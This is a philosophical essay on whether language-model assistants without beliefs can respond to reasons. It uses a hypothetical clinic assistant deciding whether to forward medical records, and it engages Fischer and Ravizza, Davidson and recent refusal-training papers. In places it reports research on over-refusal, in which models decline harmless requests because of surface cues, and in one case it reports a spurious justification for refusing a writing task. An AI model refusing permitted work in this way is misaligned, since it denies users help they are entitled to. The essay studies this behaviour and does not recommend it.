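# Reasons-responsiveness and causation by absence in AI systems that lack beliefs or intentions

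## Reasons, beliefs and refusals

Reasons-responsiveness is the property of acting in a way that would change, in a suitable pattern, if the reasons for and against the action changed. Several philosophers, most influentially John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, have argued that this property gives people control over their conduct. Causation by absence is the supposed causing of an event by something that did not happen or was not there, as when plants die because nobody watered them. Philosophers developed both ideas with humans in mind, but both now appear in everyday talk about AI systems, as when people say that a chatbot refused a request because it was harmful, or complied with one because it failed to notice a reason against it. Someone who doubts that the chatbot has beliefs or intentions may still want to talk this way, and it is unclear whether the theories allow it.

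In a hypothetical case, an assistant built on a language model handles correspondence for a clinic. A staff member asks it to forward a patient's medical records to an insurer. The patient signed a consent form last year. In one version, she has since withdrawn her consent, and the file that the assistant receives with the request contains a note of the withdrawal. In the other, she has not withdrawn it, and the file contains no such note. Everything else is the same.

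### Normative and motivating reasons

The patient's withdrawal is a normative reason against forwarding the records. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. If the patient's letter had fallen behind a cabinet, the withdrawal would still count against the transfer. Not everyone accepts that unnoticed facts count in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) retells a case of Judith Thomson's in which flipping a light switch at home will, by a freak coincidence, burn the neighbour. Many people find it hard to believe that such an unforeseeable fact settles what one ought to do, so some philosophers count only facts that the agent knows or is in a position to know.

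A normative reason is a fact that favours an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acts. The two can coincide, as when a records clerk holds back a file because the patient has withdrawn consent. They can also differ while the conduct stays the same, as when a second clerk holds back the same file because it is nearly five o'clock and she wants to go home. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, but she has been faithful, so there is no fact of infidelity to favour what he does. The fact that he believes her unfaithful explains the killing instead.

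Philosophers disagree about what motivating reasons are. Until about 2000 the dominant view was that of the American philosopher Donald Davidson, set out in a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this view, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge) toward actions of some kind and believes that the action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called this pair of attitude and belief the primary reason and held that it causes the action. He argued that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not because of that reason. He thought that to act because of a reason, the reason has to cause the action. He also pointed out that if you step on my toes, that can explain my stepping on yours only if I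 believe you did it, whereas the belief explains my action even if it is false.

The rival view holds that reasons are facts. Glock, a philosopher who has compared Davidson with Wittgenstein, thinks the two camps really disagree about whether reasons are states of believing and desiring or the non-mental things that people believe and desire. The case against Davidson starts from the experience of deliberating: Othello thinks about Desdemona's supposed infidelity and hardly at all about his own state of mind. Jonathan Dancy added what he called the normative constraint: it must be possible to act for a good reason, so whatever motivates people must be able to favour an action, and a mental state can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments like these have made Davidson's position a minority view. But since Desdemona was faithful, his opponents still have to explain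 what moved Othello. Some answer that he had only an apparent reason, others that his reason was a false proposition.

The dispute matters for machines because, if Davidson was right, a system without beliefs and pro attitudes has no motivating reasons. If reasons are facts, the patient's withdrawal can be a reason for the assistant as well as for the clerk. But most accounts still require the agent to stand in some epistemic relation to the fact, usually belief, which then becomes a condition for acting on a reason rather than the reason itself. Some philosophers require knowledge. They argue that a man who leaves for an appointment because a stopped clock happens to show the right time is lucky, not guided by the time.

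### What beliefs and intentions do

Most philosophers and cognitive scientists characterize belief by the role it plays. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides that role into what typically produces a belief (evidence), what the belief produces (behaviour that would satisfy the person's desires if the belief were true) and how it interacts with other states (it serves as a fixed point in reasoning). The clerk reads the note and comes to believe that the patient has withdrawn consent. She holds back the file, and when a colleague asks an hour later whether a research team may have a copy, she reasons from the same belief. Experimenters can separate such a belief from the fact it concerns. In studies of smoking, researchers give subjects cigarettes with or without nicotine, then tell half of each group the truth about the cigarettes and the other half a falsehood.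 In one such study, believing that the cigarette contained nicotine had a larger effect on cravings than the nicotine did.

Intentions settle what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman treats them as attitudes that control conduct, resist reconsideration and serve as inputs to further planning. A clerk who intends to post a file on Friday stops weighing whether to post it, looks for an envelope, and does not book Friday off. Davidson's early paper did not account for intentions like the clerk's. He took the phrase "the intention with which she did it" to redescribe an action in terms of its primary reason, and only later recognized that people intend things they have not begun to do.

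Whether a language model has states that play any of these roles is disputed. In the older literature, thermostats and chess computers counted as having beliefs only on very undemanding theories, or in a borrowed sense. According to the Open Encyclopedia's entry, language models may qualify under a wider range of theories if their capacities to represent the world are complex enough.

### How a language model comes to refuse

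A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example that opens with "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33, and otherwise one of two other words. A program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A refusal is therefore text that the system produces token by token, rather than silence. Once the system has produced "I can't", those words are part of the input from which the network computes everything that follows. Forwarding the records also involves producing text, in this case a command that other software carries out.

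Because the program usually draws tokens at random, it can refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on the next. Strictly speaking, the note in the file changes the probability of a refusal. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at a temperature of zero the program always picks the most likely token.

The network turns text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in the network that stay fixed after training. The activations are the numbers that a layer computes while processing a particular input. A request changes the activations but not the weights, so a patient's withdrawal can affect the assistant's answer only through the text the assistant receives. If nobody typed up the withdrawal, the normative reason still exists but cannot affect the output.

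The weights come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. In the other two stages, together called post-training, the model learns first from instructions paired with good answers, then from pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. In their textbook's example of such a pair, the question is how to embezzle money. The preferred answer begins by calling embezzlement a felony and declining to help, while the other recommends fake expense reports.

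Models can also learn to refuse at the instruction stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusal, describes the usual method, which is to train on a mix of ordinary requests with answers and harmful requests with refusals. It is often enough for refusals to make up about 5 per cent of the mix for the model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of the target answer, summed over the answer and averaged over the examples. A token given a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one given 0.9 adds about 0.1. No term in the sum represents why the refusal was right. The reason can affect what the model learns only by helping to predict the refusal, and anything else that predicts the refusal equally well can have the same effect.

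Such behaviour can also come from pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on models whose pretraining included regular reflection on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks on them succeeded 2.92 per cent of the time with one version of the method and 1.01 per cent with another, compared with 9.89 per cent for an ordinary model. The training method matters as well as the data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three kinds of post-training on three models. They found that training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision consistently produced a distinct kind of internal computation, so two systems can refuse in the same words through different computations.

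### Four outcomes and three meanings of "because"

The clinic's assistant may refuse or comply, and the patient may or may not have withdrawn consent.

| | Consent withdrawn | Consent not withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant refuses** | Refusal with the reason present | Refusal without the reason |
| **Assistant forwards the records** | Compliance despite the reason | Compliance without the reason |

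Models refuse requests when the reason for refusing is absent often enough that the problem has its own research literature. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute it to the training method just described, in which harmful requests contain harmless phrases as well as harmful ones and the model learns to refuse in response to either. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a model that should decline to explain how to shoot someone but should help with where to shoot a good photo. They found that the refusal statements in the training data encourage models to rely on surface cues such as the word "shoot", and that training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level. Sometimes the model gives a reason that doesn't justify refusing. One system in *Beyond Safe Data* declined a harmless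 writing task because, according to its reply, a Shakespearean style was not appropriate for a trip to Japan.

These findings limit what a correct refusal can show. An assistant that declines every request involving medical records will decline those where the patient has withdrawn consent. Only its refusals in cases where the patient has not withdrawn consent show that the withdrawal made no difference.

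Suppose the note is in the file, the assistant refuses to forward the records, and somebody explains that it refused because the patient had withdrawn consent. The explanation may mean only that the output varied with that fact, so that if the note were removed and nothing else changed, the assistant would forward the records, or do so far more often. This can be true whatever happens inside the assistant.

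A second meaning is that the system registered the withdrawal. To register a fact is to have an internal state that varies with the fact and can affect the output, whether or not the state is a belief. A system can satisfy the first meaning without satisfying this one. Every difference in a network's output passes through some difference in activations, but the activations may vary with something that merely accompanied the fact. Suppose the clinic stamps "REVOKED" on its withdrawal forms and the assistant's refusal depends only on that word. The assistant then registers the stamp rather than the withdrawal, so it will forward the file of a patient who wrote in her own words that she no longer agrees, and it will refuse when the word refers only to a parking permit.

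The explanation may also mean that the system treated the withdrawal as a reason not to send the file. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes sceptics about the moral agency of AI who base their view on the difference between acting for reasons and acting merely in accordance with them. The distinction is plausible in human cases. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a child, purely in the hope of a reward, is moved by the child's danger but does not respond to it as a moral reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing to be said for doing so and seems not to act for a reason. An assistant with a brute disposition to refuse when a certain activation is high would resemble him. But some philosophers think that animals and small children act for reasons without being able to represent their actions as good, which suggests that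 the standard may be lower than Quinn's example implies.

### Two questions

Keshet (2026) and *Against Coercion* (2026) disagree about whether a system without beliefs can respond to reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet argues that reasons do not guide a language model's outputs, because probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterize how the model works and random sampling is not choice. *Against Coercion* argues that a weak form of reasons-responsiveness is enough for agency and that current models arguably show some already. They differ partly because Keshet is asking what moral responsibility requires, and demands commitments that the agent owns as well as conduct that changes with the reasons. Keshet's premise about mappings does not settle whether a model is reasons-responsive in the weak sense, because a mapping from inputs to outputs may or may not produce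 conduct that changes with the reasons.

The other question is whether an absence can explain a failure to respond. When the assistant forwards the records of a patient who has not withdrawn consent, it is natural to say it did so because there was no reason against it. On Carolina Sartorio's theory of free will, that would be literally true, because absences of reasons can be among the causes of what people do. When the patient has withdrawn consent and the assistant forwards the records anyway, the explanation is that it did not register the note, which is a different absence. An engineer can trace how an activation influences the output, but not how a state the assistant never had does so. If the absence of that state explains the transfer of the records, it must do so in some other way.

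## Testing responsiveness by changing the reasons

An engineer can test whether the clinic's assistant refused because of the withdrawal by deleting the note from the file and running the request again. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), apply a similar test to people. They hold fixed the process that actually led to an action, which they call the mechanism, and ask what it would have produced if there had been sufficient reason to do something else. Their subject was moral responsibility, but their definitions are detailed enough to check which clauses a system without beliefs could satisfy.

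### Why they test the mechanism

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a case against the intuitive view that people control what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In it, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and is ready to interfere with Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to perform the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black.

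Fischer (2010) makes a similar point about a car in *Precis of My Way*. The driver steers right and the car goes right. He doesn't know that a fault in the steering would have sent the car right even if he had tried to turn left. He still guides the car in the ordinary way, which he would not be doing if he had jerked the wheel during a seizure. Fischer calls this guidance control and distinguishes it from regulative control, which includes the power to take the car somewhere else. He thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

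If Jones had had a good reason against the act, he would still have performed it, because Black would have stepped in. This makes Jones look unresponsive to reasons, but Black's interference would then have produced the act, whereas Jones's own reasoning actually produced it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore keep Jones's reasoning in place, leave Black out, and ask what that reasoning would have led him to do given the reason against the act. Carolina Sartorio also accepts Frankfurt's verdict, but she grounds control in the act's actual causes.

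The same precaution applies to software. Suppose the clinic has installed a script that sends the records whenever the assistant declines to, but the assistant sends them itself, so the script never runs. The records would have gone out whatever the file contained. To learn whether the assistant responds to withdrawals, the engineer has to switch off the script before she changes the file.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

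A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognize the reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. An agent who misses the reason fails in receptivity, and one who recognizes it but chooses or acts against it fails in reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza think this is too strict a requirement for moral responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway. He did not react to a sufficient reason, but he is surely responsible.

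Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognizes that reason and acts on it. This requirement is too weak. In an example from the same paper, a shoplifter would hold back only if a teenager were reading *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. He meets the requirement, but it would be odd to hold him responsible on that basis.

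In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness, an intermediate standard that combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. The agent must recognize sufficient reasons, some of them moral, across a range of scenarios that form an understandable pattern, but needs to react to such a reason in only one scenario.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, use the example of a concert ticket to explain why the reasons an agent recognizes must form a pattern. You buy a ticket for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have recognized the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but at $6 million you would not have. Unless you have some explanation for this, you don't seem to understand why a high price is a reason not to buy. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent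 about real and hypothetical situations and judges whether the answers are consistent, given the agent's preferences, values and beliefs. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality.

### Ten withdrawals

The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer assembles ten files in which the patient has withdrawn consent, which is a sufficient reason to refuse, and asks the assistant to forward each one. She keeps the weights and the clinic's standing instructions the same and sets the temperature to zero, so that each file has one outcome. The assistant registers the withdrawal in nine files and refuses to forward three of them. When she deletes the withdrawals from those three files, it forwards them.

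The assistant is not strongly responsive, because it failed seven times and a single failure would rule that out. It seems to be weakly responsive, because one refusal that depended on the withdrawal would have been enough. Whether it is moderately responsive depends on the file where it missed the withdrawal. If that withdrawal was a handwritten line on page 40, an observer can make sense of the pattern. If the assistant registered a withdrawal that covered only the psychiatric notes but missed an equally legible one that covered the whole record, the pattern resembles the one with the concert tickets, and the score of nine out of ten does not make the assistant moderately responsive.

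Another clinic's assistant might register only three of the ten withdrawals and refuse in all three cases. Counting refusals would not distinguish the two systems, even though the assistant that registered nine withdrawals acted on only a third of those it registered and the other acted on all of them. Fischer and Ravizza's definition favours the assistant that registered nine, because the definition is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. A patient might reasonably prefer the other assistant, which never sends out a record after registering a withdrawal.

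To tell the two systems apart, the engineer needs evidence other than the refusals that the assistant registered the withdrawal of consent. She could adapt Fischer and Ravizza's interview by asking the assistant whether each patient's consent is still in force. But her question changes the input by pointing to the fact that the assistant was supposed to pick up unprompted, so a right answer does not show that the assistant registered the withdrawal while handling the original request.

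Research on people gives some support to this worry. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reviews an experiment by Peterson and Bowler in which autistic participants did as well as others on questions of the form "if this had not happened, what would have followed?" Of the autistic participants who passed, only 44 per cent passed a standard test of whether they could work out a character's false belief, compared with 76 per cent of a control group. Performance improved when later experimenters stated the false belief in the story. Participants seem to have difficulty coming up with the unstated situation rather than reasoning about it, and an interviewer who supplies every situation would miss this difficulty.

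### Restating the definition without beliefs

Several of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements mention the agent's mental states.

| Requirement | Mental term | Restatement without the term |
|---|---|---|
| There is sufficient reason to do otherwise | None | No change |
| The same kind of mechanism operates | None | No change |
| The agent recognizes the reason | Recognition | The system registers the fact that is the reason |
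| Some of the reasons that the agent recognizes are moral | Recognition | Some of the facts that the system registers are moral reasons |
| The pattern makes sense given the agent's preferences, values and beliefs | Preferences, values, beliefs | The pattern makes sense given the system's instructions and the information it received |
| The agent chooses and does otherwise for that reason | Choice, acting for a reason | The output changes, and the registered state produces the change |
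| The agent has made the mechanism its own | Beliefs about oneself | None that keeps the point of the requirement |

Recognition is the hardest of these to replace, apart from ownership. Todd and Tognazzini explain receptivity as the ability to recognize that certain facts are considerations for or against an action. Registering a fact requires less, since the assistant might register a withdrawal just as it registers that a letter is in capitals, without treating either as counting against anything.

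Fischer and Ravizza's own description of the pattern can make up some of the difference. They want the agent to see how reasons fit together and why one is stronger than another. An engineer can look for corresponding relations among the states of a network. If a withdrawal of consent raises the probability of a refusal, a court order that forbids the transfer should raise it at least as much, and a later letter that restores consent should lower it again. The state that registers the withdrawal should also affect the response when a research team asks for a copy. A system that passed all such tests would, in every way an engineer could observe, treat the withdrawal as a consideration against sending the file. Someone who thinks that recognizing a reason means judging it to be one will reply that the restatement describes something other than recognition.

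Work on human beings provides some precedent for the restatement. *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction* (Burdman, 2021) treats reasons-responsiveness as a high-level functional property that different underlying processes can produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the store. He never decides or intends not to buy the bourbon. On one account, his mind keeps scores for the things he might attend to, and unconscious processes update them. Murray and Vargas broadly hold that mechanisms like this can give Randy control because they respond to reasons.

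But the comparison is limited, because the scores track reasons by tracking what promotes Randy's aims, and Randy also has beliefs, such as that he promised to buy bourbon. His case suggests that a process can respond to reasons without a belief or decision at the point where it goes wrong, but it does not show that a whole system could respond to reasons without having any beliefs.

### Making the mechanism one's own

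Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership requirement because somebody could secretly stimulate a person's brain so that her conduct was moderately reasons-responsive, and she would not be responsible for that conduct. On their view, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves in a certain way. Fischer (2006) lists three conditions for this in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*: the person must see that her choices and actions have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base this view of herself on the evidence.

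All three conditions concern what the person believes about herself, and Fischer insists that saying the right things is not enough. A chatbot therefore does not meet them just by apologizing and saying "I take full responsibility". Alfred Mele described Phil, a reflective man who concludes that nobody is ever really a fair target of resentment, yet who seems responsible for what he does. In response, Fischer was willing to drop the condition about being a fair target, but the remaining conditions still require a belief about one's own agency, based on evidence.

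A state that tracks which events the system's own outputs caused would not supply ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. They wanted ownership to mark a kind of engagement with one's own conduct that is missing in an addict who knows he can't resist the drug. A warehouse robot could have such a tracking state, and it would be useful for correcting mistakes, but the robot could have it without that engagement.

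A system without beliefs therefore fails the ownership requirement. This counts against its moral responsibility, but it doesn't show that the system is unresponsive to reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, the secretly stimulated person responds to reasons through a mechanism that is not his. A developer's deliberate shaping of the system need not matter either, because training is more like initial design than direct manipulation. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that someone whom a designer set on a course at the start of life can be responsible, and he uses the ownership requirement to explain why someone under direct manipulation is not.

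### Is reactivity all of a piece?

Fischer and Ravizza ask for only one scenario in which the agent reacts, because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. On this view, the assistant's three refusals show that it was also able to refuse in the other six cases where it registered the withdrawal.

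Mele objected with the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire than of going out, so he would have left if his house had been on fire that day. He therefore counts as reactive, though his fear seems to have deprived him of control. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answered that Fred's urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, unlike the urges of someone whose brain a manipulator controls. For this reason they consider Fred morally responsible, though they would not be inclined to blame him. They also maintain that his mechanism could have responded to the wedding itself.

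The fire is poor evidence for this last claim. It shows that a greater fear can overcome Fred's fear of leaving the house, but it is little help in judging whether his wish to see his daughter married could. Fischer later said he could accept a stricter condition, under which remote scenarios like the fire might not count. Michael McKenna suggested requiring reactions in more than one scenario, and *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza demand.

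Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, treat reactivity as a matter of degree. Marcia fails to collect a friend from the airport as promised because she is depressed. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film he has seen many times. Either would have gone to the airport for a million dollars, but they differ in how much circumstances would have to change before they went. The engineer could measure something similar by adding a second signature to the withdrawal, then a line in capitals, then a letter from a lawyer, and noting when the assistant begins to refuse.

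Addiction provides some evidence on whether reactivity varies with the reason. Burdman points out that heavy smokers often manage not to smoke during flights, and that in experiments people with addictions may choose money over drugs. Yet many people who try to quit succeed for days or weeks and then relapse, often several times. Fischer holds that someone who can react to one reason can react to any, and he can accommodate these facts by allowing that reacting may be very difficult in a particular context. But this makes his claim nearly impossible to test, because one can attribute any failure to difficulty.

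The claim has some appeal when applied to people, who plausibly have a general capacity to do what they judge best, whatever the judgment is about. We have less reason to expect this of a trained system. Its developers may have trained it on thousands of refusals to explain how to build a bomb and none that concerned medical records. It might then refuse every request about bombs but forward every medical file, even when it registers that the patient has withdrawn consent. Such a system can refuse, but it doesn't follow that the withdrawal of consent could lead it to refuse. The state that registers the withdrawal would have to be able to affect whatever brings about a refusal, and only examining the system can show whether it can.

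Receptivity can have gaps of the same kind. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognizes everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. If his pattern of recognition is understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen why he shouldn't. If it isn't understandable, he is not responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he recognizes. They conclude that the agent must also be able to recognize the actual reason, as shown by some scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognizes it. A parallel condition on reactivity would suit trained systems. An assistant would count as able to react to withdrawals only if it reacted to one in some scenario, regardless of how it reacts to bombs.

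Random sampling creates a further problem for any condition that a single scenario can satisfy. A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so unless the sampling program discards unlikely tokens, the assistant refuses to forward any given file in some possible run. Fischer distinguishes an ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility that something different happens by accident. Fischer and Ravizza's definition also requires that the agent do otherwise for the reason in question. If the assistant refuses in 2 per cent of runs with or without the withdrawal, those refusals are not evidence that it responds to the withdrawal. If the withdrawal raises the figure from 2 to 60 per cent, the assistant reacts to it, even though it still sends out the records in 40 per cent of runs.

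### What counts as the mechanism in a network

Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way an action comes about, and he relies on intuition to tell when two actions come about in the same way. Jones's own reasoning and Black's interference are clearly different mechanisms. Other cases are less clear, even among human beings. Coates and Swenson take the mechanism behind Marcia's failure to be her depressed practical reasoning. If they had taken it to be her practical reasoning in general, they could have counted the days when she is well and judged her much more reactive.

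One option is to identify a network's mechanism with its weights. Everything else may then vary, including the clinic's standing instructions. Suppose these tell the assistant to complete staff requests promptly. With the same weights and an instruction to check consent before every transfer, it might refuse in all nine cases where it registered the withdrawal, instead of only three (the figures are again invented). The mechanism would then look highly reactive. But the same weights may also run a shop's customer service and write sonnets, and a capable model will do almost anything under some instruction. A test that fixes only the weights therefore shows what someone could get the model to do, but little about how this assistant came to send this file.

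If the mechanism is the weights together with the standing instructions, the assistant reacts in three of the nine cases. It passes Fischer and Ravizza's test of reactivity but fails a stricter one that requires a reaction in most cases. Including the instructions fits their theory better, since the instructions were part of how the file came to be sent. But the instructions and the file both reach the network as text, and if the engineer held all of the text fixed, she would have no reasons left to vary. She has to decide which parts of the text belong to the mechanism and which describe the situation. A staff member's remark that "the patient is fine with this" could be classed as either.

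The mechanism could also be a circuit, meaning a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Suppose the three refusals came from a circuit that responds only to the "REVOKED" stamp, which the other seven files lacked. When the engineer deleted the withdrawals, she also deleted the stamps, so her test could not show which of the two had caused the refusals. If this circuit is the mechanism we hold fixed, it is not receptive to withdrawals at all. The assistant as a whole registered nine of the withdrawals, but this played no part in the refusals.

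A narrow choice of mechanism can also make a system look unresponsive when it isn't. Suppose a separate circuit writes the command that sends the records. If we treat that circuit as the mechanism of compliance, no reason could lead it to produce a refusal, because refusals come from elsewhere in the network. Every act of compliance would then count as unresponsive, even if the assistant as a whole reliably refused when it should. A claim that a system responds to reasons must therefore specify what is held fixed while the reasons change. For a clinic deciding whether to use the assistant, it makes sense to hold the weights and standing instructions fixed. An engineer who wants to explain one refusal needs to look at the circuit that produced it.

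Some philosophers assess the agent rather than a mechanism. McKenna has defended a theory of this kind, as have Brink and Nelkin in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013). For Brink and Nelkin, responsibility depends on the agent's normative competence, which consists of cognitive and volitional capacities, and on whether the situation gave her a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. An agent-based theorist can say that Black leaves Jones's capacities intact and takes away only an opportunity to use them.

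A human clerk is clearly the agent, but with the assistant, the agent might be the weights, the weights with the clinic's instructions, or all the software that reads and sends files. The problem of identifying the mechanism therefore recurs as a problem of identifying the agent. Still, the approach changes how one would judge the ten cases. Brink and Nelkin treat the cognitive and volitional capacities as equally important, so acting on only three of nine registered withdrawals would weigh more heavily against the assistant than it does for Fischer and Ravizza. They also consider the agent's situation, which matters for the one withdrawal that the assistant missed. If nobody had scanned the patient's letter into the file, the assistant would have had no opportunity to register the withdrawal, and missing it would not be evidence of a defect in its receptivity.

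## Whether responding to a reason requires believing anything

Many philosophers would say that even if the clinic's assistant registers a patient's withdrawal of consent, it does not respond to the withdrawal as a reason. They argue that responding to a reason means acting in light of it. To act in light of a fact, one must be in a state that represents the fact as true, and such a state is a belief. On this view, a system without beliefs cannot respond to reasons, however closely its behaviour follows them.

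The argument is valid, and it gives the right result for people. If a clerk withholds a file without knowing that the patient has withdrawn consent, the withdrawal is not her reason, even though she did what it required. But each premise is open to doubt, and the argument's supporters do not all mean the same thing by "belief".

### Acting in the light of a fact

Daniel Dennett pointed out that a creature's behaviour can have a reason that the creature does not grasp. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which saves it from having to share food, but the chick has no idea of this benefit. The example makes it hard to maintain that a reason for behaviour must always have been represented by a mind. It is weaker evidence that the chick responds to the reason, because the chick would push just as hard if food were unlimited. The benefit explains why cuckoos have the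 habit rather than why this one is pushing now. Similarly, developers may have good reasons for training an assistant to refuse every request that mentions a patient, but the assistant would refuse such requests even when those reasons did not apply.

In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2025) argues that there are normative reasons for smoke detectors to sound when exposed to smoke and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey. If that is right, there can be reasons for a thing to behave in a certain way even if it is not an agent. Unlike a blanket habit of refusing, the flytrap's behaviour also depends on the fact that favours it on each occasion, since the flytrap normally closes when there is prey and stays open when there is none.

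Believing a fact also differs from believing that the fact is a reason. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) discusses Nomy Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes that he morally ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he protects him. Arpaly holds that Huck is responding to the moral reasons for protecting Jim. If she is right, someone can respond to a reason without believing that it is one. But Huck has beliefs about Jim and about what will happen if he turns him in, so his case does not show that someone can respond to a fact without believing it.

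Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines someone who cannot speak and has no concepts for moral reasons, but whose sympathy, or refined habit of copying others, reliably leads them to do what those reasons favour. Gudmunsen concludes that responding to a reason requires neither a rich internal representation nor a conceptual understanding of it. Something in this person must still vary with other people's distress, or the sympathy would not come at the right moments. The example therefore still requires the person to track the relevant fact, but it would take further argument to show that whatever tracks it is a belief.

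### Davidson on having a single belief

Davidson would have refused to take that step unless the system had many other beliefs. Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, divide his position into two claims, that an intentional action needs a belief and a desire that make sense of it, and that no one can have just one belief or desire. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must understand what pouring is and believe that coffee is a liquid. Without those beliefs, her intention loses its content and no longer explains what she does.

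Believing that a patient has withdrawn her consent likewise requires believing that consent is something people give, that she had given it, and that withdrawing it ends a permission. If a system has none of these beliefs, only a state whose value rises when withdrawals are recorded, it is hard to say what makes that state about consent rather than about the word "REVOKED". Davidson thought that creatures with such attitudes differ dramatically from creatures with none, and he placed animals without language in the second group.

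Strasser and Wilby raise two objections to Davidson's view. First, infants and some animals have social abilities that strongly suggest they can take part in joint actions, although they lack the conceptual sophistication he required. Second, his view does not allow a child to acquire attitudes gradually, so the child would have to go from having none to having a full set all at once. The second objection seems more damaging. Davidson could redescribe what infants and animals do as something less than intentional action, but he would still need to explain how anyone acquires a first belief.

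If attitudes can come by degrees, a system may have states that function partly as beliefs do. What such a state is about still seems to depend on how it connects with other states, which is a weaker form of Davidson's point about content. A language model might meet this standard better than a dog, since it has learned from text in which the word "consent" appears alongside talk of permission, signatures and refusal. Experiments are needed to determine whether those connections amount to anything like a web of beliefs.

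### Thin and demanding beliefs

There is no universally accepted theory of belief, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. Representationalists identify beliefs with internal representations, while dispositionalists define them by how they correspond to behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or as rankings of such states. It concludes that there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with both.

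*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a dispositional definition of belief from Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, a person believes P when she is inclined to do what would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. Suppose P is the proposition that the patient has withdrawn. If the assistant has something like a desire to send only what patients have agreed to, its disposition to hold back her file is some evidence that it believes P. If it wants only to complete staff requests, it may believe P and send the file anyway. On this definition, nobody can infer a belief from a single response without assuming something about desires.

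The variety of definitions is a problem for the argument from belief. On a thin definition, a state that represents the withdrawal is already a belief, so the premises may all be true without excluding the assistant from responding to reasons. The assistant may well have no beliefs on a demanding definition like Davidson's, but then it is no longer obvious that only a belief can represent a fact as obtaining. To exclude the assistant, the argument needs an independent ground for thinking that a thinner state is not enough.

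### Meaning for the system itself

Keshet offers such a ground by distinguishing intrinsic from derived aboutness. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought that is intrinsically about the dog and has that meaning for her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that displays 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its aboutness is derived. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer.

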